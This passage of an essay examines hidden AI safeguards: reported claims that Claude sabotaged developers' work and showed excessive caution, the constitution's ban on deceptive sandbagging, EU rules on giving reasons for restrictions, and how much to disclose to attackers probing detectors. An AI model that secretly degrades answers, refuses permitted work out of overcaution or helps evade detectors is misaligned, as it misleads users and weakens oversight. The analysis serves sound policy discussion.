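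Doubts continued after Anthropic dropped the policy. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that in November 2026, after claims spread online that Claude was secretly sabotaging developers' AI projects, Anthropic denied having trained it to do so. Levytam (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, adds that the company had removed the hidden safeguards in June and blamed some of the recent reports on excessive caution by the model.

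The essay also asks why, if concealment makes a safeguard harder to defeat, Anthropic didn't hide its safeguards against cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater. Anthropic's explanation suggests that it chose concealment mainly to release the model sooner, not because it thought a hidden safeguard would always be stronger.

### What Anthropic asks of its models

This kind of concealment is against Anthropic's guidance for Claude, a published "constitution" that describes how the company wants the model to behave. (The list of permitted and restricted content behind the company's classifiers is a different document with the same name.) According to the constitution, as quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is holding back. It must not engage in "deceptively sandbagging", which means giving a worse answer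 on purpose while implying that it is the best Claude can do. Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself, but it should say openly that it isn't helping.

The constitution therefore separates the decision from the reasons for it. An attacker who receives a refusal without reasons learns that the request was unacceptable, but not which part caused the refusal.

This guidance describes how Claude should act and isn't quite a promise to users, whereas the hidden safeguard was Anthropic's own and acted on the model from outside. Anthropic also limits the constitution to its mainline, general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. But Fable 5 was on general release, and a user who got a weakened answer would have been just as misled whether the model or the company had decided to weaken it.

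### Reasons and appeals under European law

Some operators in the European Union must notify users of restrictions. Article 17 of the *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires hosting services, which store material for their users, to give a user clear and specific reasons when they impose a restriction because the user's material is illegal or breaks their terms. The duty covers removing, blocking or demoting content, restricting payments, suspending the service and closing an account.

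The operator must give the user these reasons by the time the restriction begins. They include the facts behind the decision, the law or rule the user allegedly broke, any use of automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. Under the Act, the reasons must be as precise as is reasonable in the circumstances, which may allow an operator to leave out the exact threshold.

Online platforms, the hosting services that also spread users' material to the public, have further duties. They must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and qualified staff must supervise the outcome rather than leave it to software. Users can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the courts. Small companies are generally exempt from these duties but must still give reasons.

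In the relevant chapter, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the duty to give reasons doesn't apply if the service has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the material is "deceptive high-volume commercial content". An operator can therefore hide a spammer's advertisements without explanation, but there is no general exception for people who probe a filter.

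This rules out one of the decoys described earlier. Showing a forbidden picture only to its uploader restricts the picture's visibility, so the operator of our website has to tell the uploader unless an exception applies. The Act's preamble mentions this practice, known as shadow banning. The operator doesn't have to disclose a silent flag, because it restricts nothing. The operator can also leave a picture out of the training data without notice. Postponing a ban, as Chen and colleagues suggest, is allowed too, because the duty to notify begins only with the ban.

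The Act applies less clearly to language models. A model's answer isn't material that the user asked the company to store, so a weakened answer probably doesn't require a statement of reasons. Closing an account might require one if the service also stores the user's files.

European privacy law may apply where the Act doesn't. The General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, restricts a company's fully automated decisions about a person if they have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. Refusing one picture would hardly qualify, but closing an account that holds years of email might. A company can still make such a decision when the law allows it, when a contract requires it or when the person has explicitly agreed. In the last two cases, the person can demand human review and contest the decision.

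People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind these decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian credit-scoring company that wanted to protect its trade secrets. Such a company must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An operator with a secret detector could have to follow the same procedure.

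### Between full disclosure and silence

Operators can disclose part of what they do. The table compares four ways of doing this.

| What the operator discloses | What an attacker learns | What an honest user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Only a general notice that it may restrict some users | That a defence exists | Suspect a restriction, but not challenge it |
| The decision at once, and the reasons later | That the detector reacted, then details that may be out of date | Appeal, at first without knowing the evidence |
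| The decision, with the evidence shown only to a human reviewer | That the detector reacted | Explain the work to someone who can see the evidence |
| An open refusal with a broad category | That the detector reacted, and to what kind of request | Rephrase, appeal or go elsewhere |

A general notice, such as Anthropic's technical document, helps least. Researchers learned enough from it to worry but not enough to find out whether they had been affected.

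Delaying an explanation works better if the operator changes the detector in the meantime. An attack of a few hundred queries can finish within a day, so an explanation sent a week later comes too late to help the attacker with it. The explanation could still help with the next attack unless the operator has changed the threshold. A photographer loses little by waiting for an explanation about one picture, but a business that has lost its account can't wait long to learn why.

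A human reviewer can examine the evidence without showing it to the user. Reviewing every flag would be expensive, so the operator might review only accounts with several flags. But the reviewer has to take the user's explanation seriously. The San Francisco father lost his account even though Google's staff reviewed it.

For Fable 5, Anthropic adopted an open refusal that names a category. The model's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, says that people using Anthropic's apps learn which model answered them, while developers who connect their own software receive a refusal with a category. The category might show an attacker which classifier to target, but it also lets a virologist know that the biology safeguard caused the refusal.

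When our website refuses a single picture, it could give the category but withhold the detector's score. Before closing an account, it should also let the owner respond to the suspicion and have someone who can see the flagged uploads judge the response. An attacker would learn from this that the account had attracted attention, but the ban would have revealed that anyway.
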